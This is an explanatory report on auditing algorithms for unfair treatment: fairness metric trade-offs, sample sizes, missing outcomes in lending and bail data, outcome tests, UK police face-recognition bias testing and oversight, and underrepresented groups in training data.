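A risk score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of people who reoffend and *x* the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, and therefore *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). With a base rate of 50 per cent, *x* must equal 1 − *y*. With a base rate of 30 per cent, it must equal about 0.43 × (1 − *y*). The same *x* and *y* can satisfy both equations only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. A second theorem shows that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

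A gap in false positive rates therefore does not prove that developers built a tool badly, but a court can still choose to reduce the gap by accepting worse results on another measure. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate while holding precision equal would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders, up from 28 per cent. She thinks it may be better to let precision differ, for example by setting a different threshold for each race. Separate thresholds would require only a modest difference in precision, but they use race explicitly, which invites a claim of disparate treatment.

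Some lenders settle the conflict much as Northpointe did. Participants in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how lenders test for discrimination, described several checks on differences in outcomes, including the *adverse impact ratio*, which divides one group's approval rate by another's (60 ÷ 85, or 0.71, for the invented lender). At one institution, staff considered a disparate impact justified if the model's predicted default rate for a group matched that group's historical rate.

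That check is weak because it uses only averages. A model that gave every applicant in group B a score of 0.20 would pass, since a fifth of the group defaults, even though it could not tell reliable borrowers from unreliable ones. It would be better to compare predicted and actual default rates at each score level and to report both kinds of error.

### How many people the test needs

An auditor should work out the necessary sample size before collecting data. To detect a difference between two error rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, each group needs about

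n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

people. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the true rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent *power*, meaning that it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five.

Suppose the false positive rates are 10 and 15 per cent. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 people without the outcome in each group. If a fifth of a group defaults, the auditor needs about 850 borrowers from it to get 680 who repaid. Smaller gaps require far more people, such as about 3,800 without the outcome in each group to distinguish 10 from 12 per cent.

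False negative rates are harder to study when the outcome is rare, because they are calculated only from people who had the outcome. At a bank where 2 per cent of borrowers in each group default, each group's sample needs about 34,000 borrowers to include 680 defaulters.

A large sample from the majority group cannot make up for a small one from the minority group. If fewer than about 400 people in the group with the 15 per cent rate repaid, no number of borrowers in the other group would bring the test to 80 per cent power. An auditor with too few people should report the margin of error rather than "no significant difference", which readers may take to mean that the groups fared equally. With 100 people in each group and measured rates of 10 and 15 per cent, the true gap could plausibly range from 14 points against the second group to 4 points in its favour.

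### Combined groups

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how averages can hide unfairness. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a model flags every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. The model flags half of each race and half of each sex, so separate checks on race and sex would show no disparity.

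Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups if each attribute can be present, absent or ignored. Even with only 40 groups, if a model treats them all equally and the auditor tests each at the 5 per cent level, two on average will look unfair by chance. The usual correction divides the 5 per cent by 40, which raises the sample needed in the earlier example from 680 people per group to about 1,440.

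The combined groups are also small. ProPublica's data included 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend. If a fifth of them were men under 25, the margin of error on that group's false positive rate would be about 5 percentage points, compared with 2 for Black defendants as a whole. An auditor should therefore choose a few combinations in advance, focusing on groups whose past treatment gives cause for concern, and treat any other disparity as tentative until it is checked on new data.

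Kearns and colleagues studied how to search a very large set of groups without listing them. An auditor takes everyone without the outcome and trains a second model to predict, from protected attributes alone, whom the first model flagged. If the second model succeeds, the people it picks out form a group with an unusual false positive rate. The researchers proved that this search is essentially equivalent to a standard machine-learning problem for which no known method is both fast and guaranteed to work on all data. Ordinary learning methods often do well in practice, though they can miss an unfairly treated group. The researchers used them to search groups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

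Their measure also gives little weight to small groups, because it multiplies a group's gap by its share of the population. A 40-point gap for 2 per cent of people counts for less than a 3-point gap for 40 per cent. This weighting makes statistical sense because error rates for small groups are noisy, but it can leave out the people the model treats worst.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows each person's outcome. But lenders usually don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and courts don't know whether detained defendants would have missed a hearing or reoffended before trial. An auditor who leaves these people out can get the wrong answer.

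Suppose loan officers at the invented lender used to make the decisions, and an auditor tests the new model on people those officers approved. The table includes only applicants who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All who would repay | 7,200 | 1,600 |
| Flagged by the model | 720 (10%) | 480 (30%) |
| Approved by officers | 6,600 | 1,100 |
| Approved by officers, flagged by the model | 660 (10%) | 110 (10%) |

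Among approved borrowers, the false positive rates are equal. The true gap of 20 percentage points does not appear because the officers had already refused 370 of the 480 creditworthy people in group B whom the model would refuse. The officers' past discrimination therefore hides the model's discrimination, and a larger sample of approved borrowers would not reveal it.

Researchers often fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same inputs. Statisticians call outcomes *missing at random* when this assumption holds. It fails if a loan officer acted on something that the files do not record, such as an applicant's nervous answer about a job. The method also requires the lender to have approved at least some applicants of every kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018)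 argues that this second condition is rarely a reasonable assumption, because experts agree on the clearest cases. If every officer refuses applicants with a recent bankruptcy, the lender has no repayment records for such applicants.

### Randomised approvals, lenient judges and bounds

The most reliable remedy is for the lender to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. The invented lender's model flags 800 people in group B and 1,200 in group A. If the lender approves a random tenth of them, it makes 80 extra loans in group B, and about 48 of those borrowers will repay. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 480 creditworthy people among the 800 flagged in group B, and a false positive rate of 30 per cent. With so few loans, the true rate could plausibly be between 26 and 34 per cent. The 200 extra loans across both groups would lose about $120,000, or 2 per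 cent of the lender's yearly profit. They would also leave about 80 people with a default on their record, which is a reason to keep the experiment small.

Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. If judges who release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of defendants see misconduct from 20, 24 and 28 per cent of those they release, a straight line through these points suggests that a judge who released everyone would see 32 per cent. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied this idea to 595,186 New York City cases handled by 268 bail judges. They trained a model to predict, without using race, whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and set it to recommend release for 73 per cent of defendants, the same rate as the judges.

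The model recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An estimate based only on released defendants would have been 1.2 points too low. This error is small, possibly because New York released most defendants. It would probably matter more for a lender that refuses most applicants.

The study also shows why audits should check more than one kind of error. Its estimates imply that the model recommended release for about 65 per cent of white defendants who would have committed misconduct, but only 49 per cent of such Black defendants. Among defendants who would not have committed misconduct, the racial gap was not statistically significant, so an audit of false positives alone could have missed the disparity.

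Arnold, Dobbie and Hull later used the same variation between judges to adjust the model's inputs (*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, 2024). A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The adjusted model removed that gap and, because it also corrected for the missing outcomes, reduced the average squared error by 12.1 per cent. The adjustment uses race, so its legality is unclear.

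Arnold and colleagues' method assumes that judges receive comparable cases and that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge. Many other studies that compare judges also assume *monotonicity*, roughly that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a stricter judge would, but this method does not. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* analyses how this assumption can fail when judges interpret evidence differently. A lender could use the same method if it assigned applications to loan officers at random, but not if one program made every decision.

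When neither remedy is available, an auditor can calculate a range for each group's false positive rate. Suppose the invented lender acts on its scores and the auditor assumes nothing about the people it refuses. Group B's rate could then be anywhere from zero, if all 800 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 42 per cent, if all would have repaid. Group A's could be anywhere from zero to 16 per cent, so the auditor cannot tell which group fares worse. But if the auditor has good reason to think that between 30 and 50 per cent of refused applicants in each group would have defaulted, the ranges narrow to 26 to 33 per cent for group B and 8 to 11 per cent for group A. These ranges do not overlap, so group B fares worse if that assumption is correct.

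In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) calculated such ranges for 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only about a third led to a loan, because the bank refused some applicants and others turned down its offer. The researchers built a score that predicts default within five months and compared its accuracy for applicants below and above the median income. Among funded loans, the score's average squared error was 24 per cent larger for the lower-income group.

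They then found that the difference could vanish only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Critics can dispute that specific threshold, but no one can tell from the data whether the true figure is 1.2 or 2. The choice of measure mattered even more. The researchers found almost no difference between the income groups in how well the score ranked defaulters above other borrowers.

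| Remedy | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similar approved people | The files contain everything relevant that staff knew | Says nothing about kinds of people whom staff never approve |
| Randomised approvals | The choice is truly random, and the people chosen take the loan | Costs money and yields few cases per group |
| Lenient decision-makers | Cases reach staff at random, and the trend continues to full approval | Needs many human decision-makers, some of them very lenient |
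| Bounds | Refused people differ from approved people by no more than a stated amount | The range may include no gap at all |

Ben-Michael and colleagues have recently developed methods for judging a proposed AI system from the incomplete records that human decisions produce, and tested them in a criminal justice setting. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says that their work improves on the rules of thumb that evaluators now use.

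In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether a better model exists, which is often the legal question when a lender or employer defends a disparity. They measure unfairness by the gap in decision rates, which an auditor can calculate without knowing any outcomes. In some cases, the observed data are enough to construct an alternative model that is more accurate for both groups and whose gap is no larger, whatever the missing outcomes are. This result does not extend to gaps in false positive rates, which depend on the missing outcomes, and they have not yet published an application to real data.

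### Comparing default rates among approved borrowers

Another test, the *outcome test*, checks whether a lender holds one group to a stricter standard. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If approved borrowers in group B default less often than those in group A, the lender may be approving only exceptionally safe applicants from group B. The test avoids the missing outcomes because it needs only group membership and the repayment records of approved borrowers. For police searches, the equivalent measure is the share of searches that find something illegal.

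The outcome test can fail because it compares averages, while a stricter standard affects the people closest to the threshold. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 25 per cent. Of 1,000 approved borrowers in group A, 900 have a risk of 5 per cent and 100 a risk of 20 per cent, so 6.5 per cent default on average. Of 1,000 in group B, 500 have a risk of 5 per cent and 500 a risk of 20 per cent, so 12.5 per cent default. The test suggests that the lender favours group B, although it applied the same rule to both groups. If the lender lowered group B's limit to 20 per cent, none of these borrowers would lose their loan, and the test would still suggest that the lender favours group B, although it now holds that group to a stricter standard.

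Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) found that it produced misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. They proposed a *threshold test*, which estimates each group's spread of risk and its threshold together. The test's results depend on the mathematical shape the analyst assumes for the spread of risk, and the analyst cannot tell from the data alone which shape is right.

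Comparing the default rates of borrowers who were only just approved is better than comparing group averages, if an auditor can identify those borrowers. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) estimated their default rates using a bank's programme to expand lending in low- and moderate-income areas. The rates were 6.9 per cent for minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for others, which is consistent with one approval standard for both groups. These borrowers defaulted between 1 and 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in their group, so group averages would have been a poor substitute.

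Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a remedy that needs much less information. They infer that a lender holds a group to a stricter standard only if it approves that group's members less often and those it approves repay more often. The invented lender approves 60 per cent of group B and 85 per cent of group A, and 93 per cent of approved borrowers in group B repay, compared with 95 per cent in group A. Group B's lower approval rate suggests a stricter standard, but its lower repayment rate does not, so the test is inconclusive.

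Gaebler and Goel proved that the combined test is correct under the main assumption that a given group's share of the applicants at each probability of repayment consistently rises or consistently falls as that probability increases. This assumption held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police stops, although they too had to estimate risk from incomplete outcomes. They applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

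The assumption can fail when safe applicants are easier to tell from risky ones in one group than in the other. In one hypothetical case, a lender uses the same threshold for everyone and approves 50 per cent of one group and 38 per cent of the other, with repayment rates of 62 and 67 per cent. The second group's lower approval rate and higher repayment rate both wrongly suggest that the lender discriminated against it.

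Outcome tests based on default also work better for lenders that charge everyone the same interest rate than for lenders that charge riskier borrowers more. For the second kind, Coots and colleagues compared returns on loans instead and found that the online platform had earned less from Black borrowers and from men. This test is harder to interpret when a cautious lender demands higher returns from riskier people. The platform did so, and its target returns for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest of any group. That caution would have made their loans more profitable than average, so it cannot explain the lower returns.

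## Comparing error rates in police face recognition

Police often have a photograph of someone they can't name, such as a still from a shop's security camera. Face-recognition software compares this *probe image* with a database of *reference images*, photographs of people whose names police know, and gives each pair a similarity score. It then lists the people with the highest scores as candidates, leaving out anyone who scores below a set threshold. If three people score 0.88, 0.79 and 0.74 and everyone else scores below 0.7, a threshold of 0.7 produces three candidates and a threshold of 0.8 produces one.

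The software can make two kinds of error. If the unknown person is not in the database, any candidate it returns is a false match. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate. If the person is in the database, the software may fail to list them, and the false negative rate is the share of these searches in which they are missed.

In retrospective facial recognition, police search a database with an old image, and a false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. In live recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, and in officer-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone in the street. In both, a false match harms the person in front of the camera.

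Testers can establish a person's identity much more easily than their creditworthiness, because they can photograph volunteers and know who is in every picture. They can also create a search with no true match by leaving the volunteer's own picture out of the database. As a result, there are no selective outcomes and little target bias.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, ran such a test on the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The 401 volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Of these, 168 were white, 111 Black, 98 Asian and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The probe images included custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures, and selfies. The database searched in the test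 held about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between Asian, Black and white men and women.

The testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three. That figure does not measure false matches, because without a threshold every search for someone who is not in the database returns a list of wrong people. The testers therefore ran another 3,914 searches for such people and counted how many returned a candidate at each threshold.

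| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

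At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 5.5 per cent for Black volunteers and 0.04 per cent for white ones. Nearly all the false matches among Black volunteers were of women, since the rate for Black men was only 0.4 per cent. Among Asian volunteers, the rate was higher for men (5.3 per cent) than for women (3.0 per cent), though chance could explain the difference. A test that compared only men with women, or only ethnic groups, would not have shown how high the rate was for Black women.

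The test is less precise than the number of searches suggests. Several photographs of one woman tend to produce the same false matches, so the margin of error depends largely on the number of people. The test included 60 Black women, and their true false-match rate at this threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent. The rate for white volunteers, 0.04 per cent, has a standard error of the same size, as would be expected if one person had produced all of that group's false matches. The gap between Black and white volunteers is far too large to be chance, but the exact ratio between their rates is unreliable.

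### How the threshold changes the disparity

At a threshold of 0.8, the Black false positive rate was nearly 140 times the white rate, and the gap between them was 5 percentage points. At 0.7, the Black rate was only about four times as high, but the gap was 39 points. Someone who wanted the disparity to look small could quote the ratio at 0.7 or the gap at 0.8. At 0.9, the software made no false matches, so there was no disparity. An auditor should therefore report the rates themselves, at the threshold police use.

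Raising the threshold to 0.9 also created a different disparity. The software then missed 13 per cent of the Black volunteers who were in the database, 9 per cent of the white volunteers and 2 per cent of the Asian volunteers. Among Black men, it missed 17 per cent. A miss does little harm to the person in the photograph, but it may matter to the victim of the crime. At 0.85, the software missed about 3 per cent of both Black and white volunteers, and the differences in false positives were too small to be statistically significant, so 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these photographs.

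A threshold that finds 97 per cent of people in the test on volunteers could find far fewer in police photographs. The volunteers' faces were in focus and fully visible, while a camera above a shop door may record a blurred face from an angle. Blur can lower the scores of true matches, so more of them could fall below the threshold.

### Who is searched for

The false positive rates are grouped by the person police search for, but the person harmed is the one the software wrongly returns. The two people usually belong to the same group, so a group's exposure depends on both the software and how often police search for its members. To separate these effects, the laboratory reweighted its results to calculate who would appear as the top false candidate, at a threshold of 0.7, if police searched for each group equally often, and again if searches followed the pattern of arrests.

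| Group | Share of false candidates, equal searches | Share of searches, if they follow arrests | Share of false candidates, if searches follow arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm. This is true of Black men, who make up about 2 per cent of the population of England and Wales and 9 per cent of the arrests in this calculation. Arrest patterns multiply their exposure by about four, and the software then roughly doubles it. It is not true of Black women, who make up about 2 per cent of the population, 1 per cent of searches and 9 per cent of false candidates. Arrest patterns reduce their exposure, but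 the software more than reverses that reduction. Even an unbiased program would still return more innocent people from whichever group police search for most.

### The size of the database

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests far more programs than the British laboratory does. In 2019 it examined 189 algorithms and found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. According to research described by the Federation of American Scientists and cited in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate among West African women over 65 that was 358 times its rate among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. NIST also uses these categories of age, sex and region of birth.

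The figure compares the worst-served group with the best-served one, so it says little about a typical pair of groups. It also can't be carried over directly to a police search. If the probability of a false match in one comparison is *f*, and a search makes *N* independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose *f* is 1 in 10 million for the men and 358 in 10 million for the women. If the database contains 100,000 people similar to the person in the photograph, 1 per cent of searches for the men and 97 per cent of searches for the women would return a false match, a ratio of 98. With 10 million similar people, the figures would be 63 and 100 per cent, a ratio of 1.6, even though the software is equally biased in both cases. In real searches, some faces attract many false matches and others none, so the rates would rise more slowly as the database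 grows than the formula implies.

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, over a hundred times as many as the laboratory used, so at any threshold false matches are probably much more common in police use than in the test. The police database also has a different mix of people. If it resembles arrests, it holds far more white men than the test database did, which gives white suspects more lookalikes and could reduce the ratio between the groups' false match rates.

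### What police did with the finding

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the council then ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

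Those percentages include every search that returned anyone, right or wrong, so they do not show how many good leads were lost at the higher threshold. Suppose that threshold was 0.9 and police photographs were as clear as the volunteers'. The software would then have found 92 per cent of true matches and produced no false ones. Since 14 per cent of searches returned a result, about 15 per cent would have had a true match in the database. The lower threshold produced results in another 41 per cent of searches, and nearly all of those would have been false.

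The calculation gives a different result for blurred photographs. If the higher threshold found only half of the true matches and the lower one found nine-tenths, returning to the lower threshold would have brought back good leads in 11 per cent of searches and only false ones in 31 per cent. Most of the lost results would have been good leads only if the higher threshold had found little more than a third of the true matches. Police could find out how many were good leads by following up a few hundred of the searches that returned a candidate only at the lower threshold.

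In its documents, the council acknowledged the reduction in bias but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, defended the system when it published the laboratory's results in December 2025. According to its *Summary* (2025), the algorithm was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances". A trained operator and then an investigating officer look at every potential match, and police treat a match as intelligence that they must corroborate before acting.

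The Home Office and the council both refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. But according to the summary, the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the police's operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where at least a tenth of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match. If police were using a threshold in that range, the "limited set of circumstances" included ordinary police use.

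### Whether human checks catch the errors

The laboratory did not test whether officers catch the software's mistakes. At the Home Office's request, the police inspectorate HMICFRS examined how forces use retrospective searches, and its findings, published in November 2026, weaken the Home Office's defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Some acted on potential matches without making enough further enquiries, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Users also uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

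They also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. This is a fairness problem as well as a privacy one, because anyone whose photograph stays in the database can still be falsely matched.

Wrongful arrests in the United States show that a human check can fail even when officers carry it out. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor-quality still from the shop's camera with his driving licence photograph. A security contractor, who had seen only the video, then picked him out of a set of photographs. Police held him for about 30 hours. Three years later, the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after software matched her face and a victim identified her from photographs.

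In both cases, the identification only appeared to be independent corroboration. The software searches a huge database for the person who most resembles the culprit, so a witness who then sees that person's photograph beside those of five others is likely to choose it, whether or not the person is guilty. A phone record that places the suspect in another town is a better check because it does not depend on the suspect's appearance. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a software match alone or on a match followed only by a photo identification.

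Most of the people in the first US cases to become public were Black. This is consistent with the test results, but it does not measure the software's bias. To calculate an error rate, an auditor would need to know how many searches police ran for each group and how many led to arrests.

### Oversight in Britain

Five British bodies share oversight of police face recognition, including the inspectorate and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection. The government considers this inefficient, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The arrangement also failed to get the ICO test results it needed, and the office learned of the bias over a year after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner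 said the office had found out only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The ICO has since audited forces' use of face recognition and found that they complied with data protection rules less well in retrospective searches than in live recognition. It told them to check their systems for accuracy and bias (Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*). On November 4, 2026, the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for current and future police technologies (Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026)). A watchdog that could demand test results and the operational threshold would not have had to rely on leaked documents or guess the threshold.

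### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia and says the algorithm has no statistically significant bias. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers. Idemia's algorithm scores similarity on a different scale. The highest score for a false match was 3,051 and the lowest for a true match was 3,981, so the algorithm made no errors for any group at any threshold between those scores.

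Outside that range, differences reappear. At a threshold of 2,010, where 5 per cent of searches without a true match returned a candidate, the false positive rate was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women. The test was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this gap, though the age differences were significant. At a threshold of 7,727, the software missed 9.8 per cent of Black women and 4.7 per cent of Black men, a significant difference.

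The new software is clearly better than the old, but a perfect score on 401 people does not rule out errors. Even if 5 per cent of Black women had faces that triggered false matches, a sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in 20. The police database is also larger than the one used in the test. In the test, each tenfold cut in the false positive rate required raising the threshold by about 480 points. If that pattern held, a database a hundred times larger would raise the highest false score by about 970 points, to just over 4,000, and eliminate the gap between the scores of false and true matches. This is a rough extrapolation, but it is a good reason to test the software on the full database, with real police images, before choosing a threshold.

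### Who is scanned

Officers' choices about whom to photograph can create a disparity before the software does anything. In South Wales, people from ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of the people officers selected for face checks in 2025 but about 7 per cent of the population, according to figures that Bot Mutiny also takes from the Guardian. A resident from an ethnic minority was therefore about four times as likely to be selected as a white resident. Even if the software wrongly matched 1 per cent of the people it checked in every group, minority residents would have about four times as many false matches per head. If it were also twice as likely to match them wrongly, they would have about eight times as many.

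The comparison with the population is crude, because the people officers meet in a city centre at night may differ from the residents of the whole area. A better comparison would use everyone officers stopped and could have photographed. It would show whether officers photograph some groups more readily than others, but not whether the stops were justified.

In live recognition, the camera scans everybody who walks past, so police influence who is scanned mainly by choosing where to put it. Through the watchlist, they also influence who can trigger an alert.

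### What records of use leave out

Police reports on live face recognition give error rates that look much lower than those from laboratory tests. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that a trial at London railway stations scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match. The trial led directly to no arrests. The Metropolitan Police reported one false alert among almost half a million faces in Croydon, though Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation.

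One reason these rates are so low is that a watchlist is much smaller than the national database. Another is the choice of denominator. Bot Mutiny reports that police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months, made 122 arrests as a result and counted nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert for every 153,000 faces, or one for every 14 arrests. The first figure matters to a passer-by, and the second is closer to what an officer needs to know when the system raises an alert. Nine errors are too few to show whether error rates differ between groups.

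The public log *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists the threshold, the size of the watchlist, the number of faces scanned and the number of incorrect alerts for each deployment. During three days at the Welsh port of Holyhead, the cameras scanned 2,038 faces and raised no alerts. The log cannot show whether someone on the watchlist walked past undetected, because nobody knows who the travellers were. It also has no column for ethnicity, so an auditor could not calculate error rates by ethnic group even if there were more errors.

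Records of retrospective searches are even weaker. Police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match, according to the inspectorate's figures as reported by CaraComp. It is unclear how many of those matches were correct. In Scotland, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of a positive match in only 81 of 4,006 searches, or 2 per cent. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the Scottish figure covers two databases and counts only recorded successes. Still, the difference suggests that most possible matches do not lead to an identification.

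Most of these errors are never recorded as errors. An operator who rejects a candidate on sight may record nothing. A person whom police question and release may never learn that software suggested their name. If an innocent person is convicted, the match is recorded as a success. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. In live recognition, by contrast, a person stopped after a false match knows about the stop. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, said that police detained him for 30 minutes after cameras wrongly identified him, and he took the Metropolitan Police to court.

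Undercounting can also hide a disparity. Suppose a year's searches return 100 innocent people from group A and 200 from group B, and officers treat all of them as possible suspects. If 20 per cent of the errors in group A are discovered but only 10 per cent of those in group B, perhaps because people in group B are less likely to complain, the records will show 20 errors for each group. To avoid this, a force could take a random sample of searches, record the ethnicity, age and sex of every candidate, and have a separate team establish from evidence other than appearance whether each one was the person in the photograph.

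## Finding out who is missing from the training data

Tests of face-recognition software can show which groups it serves worst, but they rarely show why. A common explanation is that developers trained the software on too few pictures of those groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tests this idea by removing groups from training sets. According to the paper, influential laws and standards treat representation as central to preventing discrimination. But models sometimes predict well for a small group and badly for a large one. An auditor therefore has to find out which groups are missing and whether their absence affects the results.

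### How the larger group sets the rule

A learning algorithm usually looks for the formula that makes the fewest mistakes overall. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the overall error as the average of the groups' errors, weighted by each group's share of the population. For the invented lender, which has 8,000 applicants in group A and 2,000 in group B, this gives

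overall error = 0.8 × (error in group A) + 0.2 × (error in group B)

Cutting group A's error by 1 percentage point therefore improves the total as much as cutting group B's by 4.

Suppose a model's only input is whether an applicant's income swung sharply in the past year. In group A, 750 of the 1,000 applicants with such a swing defaulted, compared with only 50 of the other 7,000. In group B, where many people run seasonal businesses, a fifth of the 600 applicants with a swing defaulted, as did a fifth of the rest.

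| Rule | Mistakes, group A | Mistakes, group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone with a swing | 300 | 760 | 1,060 |
| Refuse nobody | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |

The algorithm selects the first rule because it makes fewer mistakes in total. In group B, this rule refuses 30 per cent of the defaulters and 30 per cent of the people who would have repaid, so it works no better than refusing applicants at random. If the groups had been the same size, refusing nobody would have led to fewer mistakes overall, but the lender would then have approved every defaulter in group A. When a model can use only one rule, balancing the data just changes which group the rule suits.

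A better model would also use type of work, and treat a swing as a warning only for salaried people. It needs enough examples to learn this exception. Suppose the files contain 10 seasonal workers with a swing, and the true default rate for such people is 20 per cent. About a third of the time, at least three of the 10 will have defaulted, and the model would then refuse all similar applicants at the lender's usual threshold of 0.25. With 200 such files, the recorded default rate would exceed the threshold less than 4 per cent of the time.

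Having few examples of a group does more damage when the outcome is also rare, such as credit default or violent crime. *Conscientious Classification* (2019) explains that developers often simplify a model by removing patterns that few cases support, and the model may then learn nothing about what a small group's good applicants look like. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows that if the missing cases are a group's good ones, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the remaining data can reject the whole group. Suppose 80 of 100 similar borrowers in group B repaid, but the lender deleted most of its files on closed accounts and kept only 16 of those 80, along with all 20 files on defaulters. The default rate in the files is then 56 per cent instead of 20.

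### When scarcity does no harm

If the same rule holds for both groups, the model can learn about one group from examples of the other. If income swings predicted default equally well for seasonal and salaried workers, the lender could train its model on group A alone and still make good predictions for group B.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested when a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy for that group, using medical images and online comments. They trained pretrained models further on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 per cent. On chest X-rays, the model was equally accurate for older patients whether all or none of the additional images showed older patients. On pictures of skin lesions, it was almost 10 per cent less accurate for images from one source when the additional training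 included none from that source.
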